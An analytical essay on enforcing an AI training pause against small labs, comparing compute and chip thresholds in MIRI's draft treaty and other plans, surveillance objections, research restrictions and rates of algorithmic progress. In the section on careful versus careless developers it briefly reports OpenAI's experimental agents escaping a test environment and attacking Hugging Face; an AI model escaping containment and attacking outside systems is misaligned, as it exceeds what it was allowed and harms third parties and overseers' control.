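| *A Narrow Path* | above 10^25 FLOP | above 10^27 FLOP | above 10^17 FLOP/s, about 100 H100s | above 10^19 FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | above 10^25 FLOP | above 10^27 FLOP | above 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s | above 10^20 FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100s |
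| Al Ramiah and colleagues ("Pause Button") | none given | above 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |

The last row needs some caution, because two papers that Koopmanschap helped to write treat 10^25 FLOP differently. Koopmanschap and Barten record it as a ban. The "Pause Button" paper mentions both 10^25 FLOP and a cluster speed of 10^20 FLOP per second as examples of figures in regulatory proposals, and says that crossing them would trigger closer scrutiny. A cluster of that speed has about 100,000 H100s and could perform 10^25 FLOP in 28 hours. A hardware limit set at that speed would not affect any small lab.

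Only the MIRI draft would require the ten-person lab with 64 H100s to register. The first section's company with 1,000 chips would also need a licence under *A Narrow Path*, and it is right at the limit in *Keep the Future Human*. The rich company with no revenue and 10,000 H100s, which was exempt from most of the duties in the American laws and bills, would need a licence under both plans and has reached the size at which *A Narrow Path* bans clusters. None of these rules depends on a company's revenue, so a company could not avoid them by delaying sales.

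In other respects, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* are closer to Amodei's position than to MIRI's. They would ban training above roughly the level of today's frontier models, if Hot Air's estimate of 10^27 FLOP is right, and leave most small developers alone. The MIRI draft would set the limit at a thousandth of that.

*Keep the Future Human* also depends more on honest reports than *A Narrow Path* does. Both plans require a licence for training that uses 10^25 FLOP. An unlicensed cluster just under the size limit in *A Narrow Path* would take about three years to perform that much computation, while one just under the limit in *Keep the Future Human* would take about 116 days. Under the second plan, a developer could legally own 999 H100s, train for four months and not report that it had crossed the threshold. MIRI's approval threshold has the same weakness on a much smaller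 scale.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would rely more on the chips themselves. They suggest building limits into the hardware, such as a cap on total operations, a licence without which the chip stops working, or a fixed set of other chips that it can connect to. These limits would restrain an owner even if the authority did not know who the owner was, which no register can do. But the chips that small labs own today do not have these features. Scher and colleagues think that secure versions are two to five years away and that owners of existing chips might decline to update the software. They therefore want to move the chips to sites where people can watch them. Theirs is the only one of the eight proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten that includes this step.

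Some treaty drafts pay less attention to hardware. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposes a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. *New AI safety treaty paper out* summarises a plan in which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits above a compute threshold and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Both would need a way to find out who had crossed the threshold.

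### Is 16 chips too strict?

Sixteen H100s are about the size of a well-funded university lab's cluster, according to MIRI. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so nobody would reach the limit with a few old gaming machines. MIRI wanted a number high enough to leave hobbyists alone and low enough to make banned training impractical, and says the technical body might have to lower it to eight. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggested eight of the best chips from 2024 as a possible limit. The book's online draft treaty uses 16 in *Article V Chip Consolidation*.

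One critic of the proposal has argued for about 64. The largest training runs at the time took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If an H100 performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 16 of them would need almost 2,000 years for such a run, which is far longer than any ban would last. Since models of that size had caused no catastrophe, the critic thought it would be enough if an unmonitored cluster took about 50 years to match them. Allowing for a tenfold improvement in methods, the sum is:

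(5 × 10^25 FLOP) ÷ (64 × 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second) = 1.56 × 10^9 seconds, or about 50 years

The critic added that 16 chips would not have enough memory for a frontier training run anyway.

The authors answered that the critic was using a different target from theirs. They want to keep people from reaching 10^24 FLOP, which is a 500th of the amount in the critic's calculation. They also prefer to assume 8-bit training, which doubles the speed of each chip. With those assumptions, 64 H100s would reach the banned amount in six months instead of two years. The critic's calculation also allows for only a tenfold gain from better methods over 50 years, which is very little unless the treaty's research restrictions work well.

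The disagreement about 16 chips is therefore mostly about the ban at 10^24 FLOP. Anyone who accepts that ban and wants an unmonitored cluster to need two years to break it will get a limit of 16 chips. With a ban at 10^25 FLOP, the same reasoning gives about 160 chips, and at 10^26 FLOP about 1,600. The ten-person lab could then keep its servers.

Governments may also find a ban at the lower number, 10^24 FLOP, hard to take seriously, because the European Union's AI Act presumes a systemic risk at 10^25 and California starts at 10^26. The authors reply that they chose their threshold mainly for safety and that lawmakers may have chosen theirs for political convenience. That is a reasonable defence, but it does not make a government more likely to adopt the number.

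Others think the limit should depend on what authorities can enforce. If someone could build a superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, it would take 28 hours on a single H100. No inspectorate could prevent that, so a sensible plan should not rely on stopping it. MIRI gave this consideration less weight. It acknowledges that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably, and the commentary on the draft treats anything below 100 chips as potentially quite hard to find. Since a dishonest lab with 64 chips has a fair chance of staying hidden, the lab with 64 chips that registers may do so mainly because it is law-abiding.

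### Why the draft restricts research too

A limit on chips becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year and to fewer than two after two years to hold capabilities constant. Enforcement would soon have to extend to home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

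Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of about seven, a reduction that would ordinarily take roughly two years. An authority might get little warning of the next such invention. Someone might also develop a kind of AI that needs few specialised chips, and a register of chips would then be of little use.

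The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips or new ways to make them. The technical body would allow some of this work under monitoring and ban the rest. Specialised research, for example on medical diagnosis or robots for particular tasks, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

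For small teams, this could be a bigger change than the chip rule. Prime Intellect and Nous Research work on the kind of distributed training that the draft restricts, and they might have to stop that work even if they never trained another large model. The ten-person lab could still adapt old models for its law firms, but if one of its engineers found a way to halve the cost of training, the lab might have to report the discovery through a secure channel and tell nobody else.

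Academics would face a similar problem. A doctoral student who tests a new training algorithm on eight chips is well below every compute threshold, but the research rules have no minimum size. If the technical body had banned that line of work, the student could not do the experiment, the supervisor could not oversee or teach it, and a journal could not publish it. The draft covers methods that would "dramatically" reduce the compute needed for highly capable systems, yet a researcher often cannot tell how large an improvement will be before trying it. Researchers could ask the technical body for a ruling, but a small startup may not have lawyers to help with that, as a university does.

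Each member state would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and to punish violations. The coalition could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, track their employment and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because they estimate that the leading companies have only around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and millions have basic technical knowledge of the field, and any of them could have the next important idea.

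The authors admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they cite cases in which governments have done it. Since 1946, American law has treated much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even outside the government. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. The United States also controlled encryption exports as weapons exports until 1996. From 1994, an international centre helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. A similar scheme might persuade some AI researchers to change fields, and would be much less objectionable than threatening them with prison.

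The nuclear comparison is limited, because a bomb also requires rare materials and large facilities. Scher and colleagues concede that work on alternative kinds of AI might take only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a later paper by Scher with more than 20 ways to verify research restrictions, including international search warrants and automated reviews of training code that involve a person only when something looks suspicious. It singles out whistleblower protection as the easiest to introduce. That should work better at a company with hundreds of engineers than in a team of three friends, who may have nobody to report them.

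An authority that banned small teams from publishing would also lose its easiest way of finding out who they are.

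## The case that small labs cannot be policed at an acceptable cost

The MIRI treaty's drafters have misgivings about restricting research and policing home computers. Many critics of a pause share these misgivings and conclude that governments should leave small developers alone. They include libertarians, conservatives, rival AI companies and some people who worry a great deal about AI. Their aims differ, but most think that finding and stopping every unknown lab would do more harm than the labs would.

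Much of the recent argument is about *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Chip factories, chip buyers and data centres must register and accept inspections, and each country eventually gains the power to halt the other's AI chips. Companies must publish their research, and after 2030 they may no longer train new open-weight models.

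### Surveillance

The best-known objection to rules of this kind runs as follows:

- Somebody could train a dangerous model on a small amount of hardware.
- To catch every training run of that size, an authority would have to watch a very large number of ordinary computer owners.
- A free society should not accept that much watching, even to prevent a serious harm.
- Therefore, a pause should not try to reach small labs.

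How much surveillance a free society should accept is a value judgement, unlike the factual questions of how much hardware a dangerous model takes and how many people own that much. The two sides are closer on that judgement than they sound, given that MIRI has misgivings of its own.

Supporters have a good factual answer for the largest models. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defends Plan A by pointing out that an H100 chip costs about $40,000, so a cheaper computer cannot contain one. Linking ordinary devices together is very inefficient, and Plan A estimates that training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, makes a similar point about the cost of chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of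 2023, on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips at $10,000 each, or $250 million in total.

The answer is weaker for small runs. MIRI would ban new training at about a thousandth of today's frontier scale. By simple proportion, a run that size would take 0.005 to 0.01% of the world's phones and computers, which is still hundreds of thousands of machines. But a secretive lab would buy a few AI chips instead. An authority would therefore have to watch the buyers of small numbers of AI chips, such as universities, hospitals, banks and startups. There are far more of these buyers than leading companies, but far fewer than computer owners.

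Alexander suggests that monitoring would be tolerable, comparing chip rules with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register, accept inspections and guard their stock, and pharmacies record each sale. Doctors and patients put up with paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and the rules have not turned the country into a police state. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for annoying regulation.

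The comparison works well for factories and large data centres, but less well for a chip that a small lab already owns. Even with medicine controls, some pills reach illegal buyers, and the authorities tolerate it. A government that wants to slow AI down can tolerate some evasion too, but MIRI cannot, because it fears a single success anywhere. Alexander himself mentions that when governments tried much harder to suppress cocaine, they used no-knock raids, street searches and sniffer dogs at airports.

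He also concedes that the rules might one day affect consumer devices. If production of phones and laptops roughly doubled, as it would by the mid-2030s on current trends, Plan A would consider limiting it or redesigning the chips so that they could not train AI.

In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn worries about a different kind of surveillance. Under Plan A, governments could tap the optical cables in data centres and read what people send to AI systems. The plan includes a promise that companies will not store some of this text, but guarantees this only for computing capacity equal to 100,000 H100s worldwide. Capacity equal to another 100 million H100s would carry a partial guarantee, and up to 100 billion would carry none. Plan A has elaborate measures to keep countries from leaving the deal, but 1a3orn says it has almost nothing to make them keep the privacy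 promise.

One reader replied that the American government can already obtain conversations with AI systems from the companies that run them. Another answered that demanding particular records on suspicion is very different from tapping the hardware, which seems right. One of Plan A's authors then offered to drop the ban on open-weight models and to protect a much larger share of conversations, and said that the plan would still work. If so, inspectors could count chips without much of the loss of privacy. An inspector needs to know whether a cluster is training a new model, which does not always require reading what its users write.

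### A line that has to keep falling

The number of people under surveillance might grow. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, on Overcoming Bias, that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for the past four years, with a range of three to thirty. More companies and countries can therefore afford powerful AI each year, so a government that wants to keep the same control over a given level of capability must regulate more of them. Sooner or later, it must either become very intrusive or give up that control.

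Larger limits have to shrink in the same way as MIRI's 16-chip limit. If the need for compute falls by a factor of *r* each year, a limit of *L* chips must be down to *L* ÷ *r*^*t* after *t* years. Take a starting limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents, chosen only for illustration:

| Years after the start | Limit if the need falls threefold a year | Limit if it falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
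| 1 | about 33,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | about 11,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | about 3,700 | 100 |
| 4 | about 1,200 | 10 |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate in *Is a pause enforceable?* that a pause stops being enforceable when a training run needs fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or sooner if people hide their chips. In the table, the limit reaches that point after one year at the faster rate and a little over two years at the slower one.

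Hanson's figure probably exaggerates the problem for training rules. It measures the price of answers, which also falls because chips get cheaper and companies learn to run finished models more efficiently. The threefold rate MIRI uses is for training.

A pause might also slow progress, because the leading companies could no longer test new methods at full scale. A machine learning engineer commenting on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post expects the opposite, arguing that researchers have more ideas than computing power and would spend a pause catching up on ways to save compute. With 1/52 of the chips, the engineer writes, a three-week training run would take three years, or perhaps one year after several months of efficiency work. The engineer offers this as a reason a pause would fail, but even with those savings the run would take far longer than three weeks.

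Many supporters of a pause would be content with such a delay. Hanson's argument assumes that the government wants to hold back a given capability indefinitely, which is a policy choice rather than a fact about technology. Under Plan A, the permitted level of capability would rise gradually. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that the deal would allow ten more years to study AI systems before anyone built superintelligence.

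*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* estimates that a secret project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading labs had before the deal. It gives such a project about a 10% chance of building an AI that outperforms the best human experts before 2040 without anyone noticing, and puts the chance that the deal collapses or badly weakens by then at about 50%. These are the plan's own figures and rest on a good deal of guesswork. If they are roughly right, though, politicians failing to keep the deal going is a bigger risk than cheating. The estimate for cheating also assumes a project that competently diverted chips in advance, which few small labs could do.

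Other critics fear that a pause would last too long rather than fail. Matthew Barnett warns in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, from the 2023 debate on pausing AI, that governments could keep extending a temporary measure. His example is Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) considers a very long stop unlikely because people would not forget about something so useful. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. But Germany knowingly gave up a useful technology, even though it could see its neighbours still using it. Under a worldwide pause, people would have no such neighbours to show them what they were missing.

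### The careful stop and the careless go on

Suppose enforcement is imperfect, as everyone expects. Sceptics then argue that a pause would be worse than useless:

- A pause stops only the developers that authorities can see or that choose to obey.
- The developers it misses are less careful than those it stops.
- They continue to improve their models and take the lead before the pause ends.
- It is more dangerous for careless developers to lead than for careful ones.
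- Therefore, a pause increases the danger.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that a pause would take the lead in cybersecurity away from defenders and let attackers catch up. Anang Mittal, a former Republican congressional staffer, makes a similar argument about China in *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*. He points out that Chinese models are only months behind American ones. About seven in ten new open models this year build on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Mittal expects that Americans would use just as much AI during a pause, but that more of it would be Chinese.

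Whether the missed developers are less careful than the visible companies varies by developer. A lab that hides from the authorities is probably not very careful, but a university that falls below the threshold may be. The visible companies also have accidents. Mittal's article begins with one from July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

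A small lab would also have to reach the frontier before it could take the lead, and a frontier training run costs about $700 million, which is hard to spend in secret. The argument is therefore much stronger against a pause that leaves out large Chinese companies than against one that misses a few startups.

The claim that careless leaders are more dangerous involves values as well as facts. Most people would accept it for ordinary risks, but MIRI sees little difference between careful and careless leaders when it comes to superintelligence, because it thinks nobody knows how to build one safely.

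In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that one leading company stop its most advanced training, move the staff to safety research and product work, and resume training if others do not follow. This could limit the company's losses from pausing. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others had followed. It could probably tell whether a well-known rival had stopped, but not whether an unknown lab had, at least until that lab released something impressive.

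Hardly anyone now defends a simpler voluntary pause. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the organisers of a debate later that year could find nobody to defend the idea.

A treaty would bind more developers than a promise, but some states would still ignore it. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning. There were five recognised nuclear states when the treaty came into force, and four more countries have acquired the bomb since, including North Korea and Pakistan. The article credits American protection of allies more than the treaty for keeping the number from rising further.

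But four new nuclear states in more than half a century is a fairly good result, given that President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Imperfect enforcement, through some mixture of treaties, alliances and pressure, was enough to slow the spread of nuclear weapons considerably. AI will be harder to contain if developing it comes to require only equipment that many people own.

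### Who decides who may compute

To enforce a limit on training, somebody has to decide who may use large amounts of computing power. Critics say that governments and large companies would use that authority for their own benefit, and that courts and voters could not reliably stop them. They argue that the resulting tyranny or monopoly would be worse than the risk the limit was meant to prevent.

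The first part is true almost by definition. How officials would behave and how well courts would restrain them are questions of fact that nobody can settle in advance. How to weigh a risk of tyranny against a risk of catastrophe is partly a question of values. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose put the two on the same level, describing a permanent global tyranny as "itself an existential risk".

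Séb Krier, who works at an AI company and used to work for the British government, makes a similar case against Plan A. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes his argument that the machinery of the state has enabled more of history's horrors than commerce has. Plan A would add network taps and a way to shut down 90% of training compute. Krier thinks the plan's checks can catch countries that break the deal but would do little against governments that abuse it.

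The AI Futures Project answers that the American government already has most of these powers. The president can direct companies under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, or block a model with export controls. Plan A would at least let the public and other governments see what officials were doing.

*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, recounts how the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. The company could comply only by switching them off for everyone. In *Government control of AI has begun*, Shakeel Hashim discusses other White House decisions about who gets access to dangerous capabilities. He warns that people who like such discretion under one president may dislike it under the next.

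These cases support both sides. Officials can interfere with AI companies without a pause law, and a law with clear criteria might restrain them. But a government that uses emergency powers against a company spends political capital and may lose in court, as one reader of the Plan A reply pointed out. A permanent register and a ready-made off switch would make interference easier.

A commenter on *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that every plan that spreads power widely has a nearly identical version that does not, and that the governments in charge would prefer that version. The commenter asks why China would accept the privacy rules if it could have the same deal without them. One of Plan A's authors replied that power comes in degrees, and that several governments watching each other are much better than one dictator. This is a fair answer to the fear of a single tyranny, but it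 doesn't explain why the governments would keep the privacy rules.

Large companies might also gain, as critics of Anthropic's bill warn. Mittal compares a pause to India's License Raj, a permit system under which big businesses hired lawyers and befriended officials while small ones stayed small. He adds that regulators would need the largest AI companies to help them define what was banned.

A freeze could protect the leaders even if it required no paperwork. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, told the American broadcaster NPR that his institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If everyone stopped, that gap would remain. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objects to a "blanket, privately coordinated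 slowdown" for the same reason.

This complaint conflicts with the previous argument, that a pause gives the lead to those who ignore it. Bellamy's institute can catch up if only the leaders stop, but not if everyone does. The same pause can't both help a company catch up and prevent it from doing so, although it could hold back law-abiding small labs while secretive ones moved ahead. Drafters who try to avoid one problem will usually make the other worse.

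Plan A tries to avoid this by making companies publish their training methods. It projects that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Alexander is less confident. A government could adopt the ban on open-weight models, which concentrates power, without the duty to publish, which spreads it.

### Against any pause, or only a wide one

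Some sceptics would reject a pause of any size. Chris Koopman and Kevin Frazier oppose even the halt to data centre construction that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026. They say in *Myopathy of Bernie & AOC's pausing data centers* (2026) that pausing data centres is pausing AI. Anton Leicht thinks, in *Press Play To Continue*, that people who care only about preventing catastrophes should oppose a pause too, because the versions most likely to become law would set safety back.

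Mittal rejects a pause but would accept guardrails for the largest frontier models, for autonomous systems with internet access and for AI tools connected to biological laboratories. These guardrails might well cover some small developers, since a ten-person company could build a tool for a biological laboratory. An authority would still have to find that company, even without a pause to enforce.

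Others accept a slowdown but would confine it to the large companies. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. The auditors would not need to search for small clusters, so most of the surveillance argument would not apply to this plan.

It is often unclear whether critics object to any pause or only to one that other developers don't join. Amodei objects to a pause partly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant developer. Better enforcement could win Amodei over only if he would.

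A slowdown limited to large companies can last only as long as the other developers stay behind. If Bellamy's estimate is right, his institute would catch up with the leaders in about six months at its present pace. Few small labs have government backing, so most would presumably take longer.

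## How close a small lab can come to the most capable models

Bellamy's institute has a government's money, but a pause would be harder to enforce on developers who need only a few million dollars, because there could be many of them. Some have already come within a year of the leading models on public tests. It is less clear whether they could have done so without the leading developers' methods and outputs, or whether any of them could go on to build something more capable.

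### What small labs have trained

DeepSeek, an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s (a version of the H100 with slower connections, made for the Chinese market) in just under two months. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Applying the rule of thumb used earlier to only the active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was about as good as GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model.

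DeepSeek had published open-weight models since 2023, and in 2024 one of them set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. Most investors noticed DeepSeek only in January 2025, when it released R1, a version of V3 that reasons step by step before it answers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP of compute to train. OpenAI's comparable model, o1, may have taken ten times as much, though Epoch AI calls that figure a speculative guess.

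Arcee AI was much smaller, with 30 people and just under $50 million in total funding, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look*. It used to adapt other developers' models for its customers. Its chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, recalls in Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* that 64 H100s were enough for that work. Arcee released its own model with 4.5 billion parameters in July 2025 and Trinity Large, which has 400 billion, six months later.

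Arcee trained Trinity Large in 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, according to The Decoder. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) states that the model has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which implies about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If a B300 does the work of two H100s, Arcee went from 64 H100-equivalents to about 4,100 in half a year. The new cluster would have needed about eight months to reach 10^25 FLOP at the pace of the Trinity run, but only about 71 days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

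The company says it spent $20 million on four models, including salaries and data. VentureBeat's *Arcee's new open source Trinity Large Thinking is the rare powerful U.S.-made* attributes the whole sum to the 33-day run, which seems too high. If a B300 rents for $5 an hour, twice the price assumed earlier for an H100, renting the chips for that run would have cost about $8 million.

Arcee reported that an early version of Trinity Large scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek-R1 had scored 71.5% a year earlier. This suggests that Arcee was roughly a year behind DeepSeek, which was a little behind OpenAI, though one test of an unfinished model is weak evidence. Nathan Lambert, who interviewed Atkins, said that Arcee's earlier models "weren't catching national news" but that people in the field knew about them. An official who followed open models could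 have known in July 2025 that Arcee trained its own models, but not that it was about to use 64 times as much hardware.

Two better-funded Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), have come closer to the leaders. Both were well known before the releases in the table, Moonshot for its Kimi chatbot. The scores are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one number.

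| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | unknown | 154 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 145 |
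| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scored slightly below GPT-5, which was then less than six months old. The scores have error ranges of several points, so the two models may be equally good. Kimi K2.5 took under a tenth of the compute, if the guess for GPT-5 is right. Epoch AI does not list chips, duration or cost for these runs. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, matching the computation in the Kimi K2.5 run would take 1,000 H100s 67 days and cost about $4 million. A real lab would probably need longer, since DeepSeek got only about a third of the assumed speed from each of its chips.

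All four small developers used less than 10^25 FLOP in these runs, so their compute would not have brought them under any of the American laws and bills described earlier. MIRI's draft treaty would have banned all of these runs. In January 2026, therefore, neither a 10^25 nor a 10^26 FLOP threshold separated near-frontier models from the rest.

The newest models may have used more. In July 2026 Moonshot released a model that rivals Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Epoch AI's table dates from May, so it does not include this model.

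### How fast the compute requirement falls

GPT-4 took more than three times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored 22 points lower. Researchers have tried to turn comparisons like this into a yearly rate of efficiency gains, but they measure different things, and their estimates range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

The lowest figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. They estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well fell by a factor of about 3 each year from 2012 to 2023. To get this figure, they compared how well models predicted text given their size and amount of training data, and treated better methods as equivalent to extra parameters and data. The paper covers only pretraining, and its data end before developers began training models to reason at length.

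For a later estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their results on 38 benchmarks, and assumed that a model's position depends on its training compute and the quality of its methods:

capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from more compute, and *b* represents the quality of methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. The average across three families of Llama models was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

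That figure depends heavily on twelve Llama models. Estimates from single model families include 4 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues also left out models they knew had been trained on the outputs of stronger ones, because the stronger model's compute would distort the comparison. This makes sense for a study of methods, but small labs are free to train on stronger models' outputs, and many do.

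MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability score falls after a model first reaches it. For each level of capability, the paper fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with the least training compute. The median slope implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average implies a factor of about 60. The author's best guess is 20, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 200.

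A good objection in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is that if the first model to reach some score was trained wastefully, the next one will look like a breakthrough even if nobody has discovered anything. In Epoch AI's table, for example, the updated DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet after three months with an eighth of the compute, which works out to an efficiency gain of several thousand times a year. Either DeepSeek had better methods or data for those tests, or it learned from other models, or Anthropic had used more compute than it needed to, but DeepSeek obviously did not become thousands of times more efficient than Anthropic. The rates in MIRI's analysis are just as erratic, ranging from about 2 times a year at one capability level to 30,000 times a year at another.

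The author reran the numbers without the two models that the critic suspected most, and got 16 and 44. The critic still thought the method unreliable but agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catching up. The author forecast that a model could match DeepSeek's September 2025 model a year later with about a twentieth of the compute. The critic's forecast was similar, at about a thirteenth. That year is over, but the index they used has since switched to harder tests, so nobody can check the forecasts just by looking up current scores.

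For a regulator, the practical question is how long a threshold lasts:

years = log(compute needed today ÷ compute available) ÷ log(yearly factor)

The middle column shows how soon a lab could reach a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today using only 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $700,000. The last column shows the same for a capability that needs 10^27 FLOP, roughly the scale of today's frontier models.

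| Yearly fall in compute | From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | From 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The two faster rates suit estimates of when a small lab could copy what a leader has already done, with the leader's help, but they are much too fast for estimating when it could do something new. Even for copying, 60 times a year is probably too high, because it depends on the erratic slopes. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. At 10 times a year, the compute needed would fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP in two years.

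*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three sources that put progress at 3 to 4 times a year. These sources support the low end less than they seem to, because one is a guess by Amodei and another measures the price of running finished models.

Progress may also not be equally fast at every scale. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the transformer beat an older type of network by a factor of 6 in a tiny training run and by 26 in one thirty times larger. If other inventions work like this, part of the measured progress came from the leaders' ever larger runs, and a lab with a fixed supply of chips would gain less. One such study puts progress at only 2.2 times a year at 10^23 FLOP, so closing a hundredfold gap would take almost six years. But the study extrapolates from runs at least 100,000 times smaller and does not count gains from better data, which Epoch AI thinks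 account for much of the progress.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models offer a more direct measure, because anyone can test them on the day they come out. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they lagged the best closed models by an average of three months. In May 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

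The lag is longer for some of the skills that worry governments. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model for cyberattack and defence tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. Amodei had said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, so his lower figure was about right. The lag was about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about flat-pack furniture.

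Public tests may also make trailing labs look closer to the frontier than they are, because those labs can train for them. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones that developers cannot practise on, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month gap would then be closer to eight months. Lambert thinks a popular index makes open models look better than they are. He writes on Interconnects that the best closed models keep making new kinds of work possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up".

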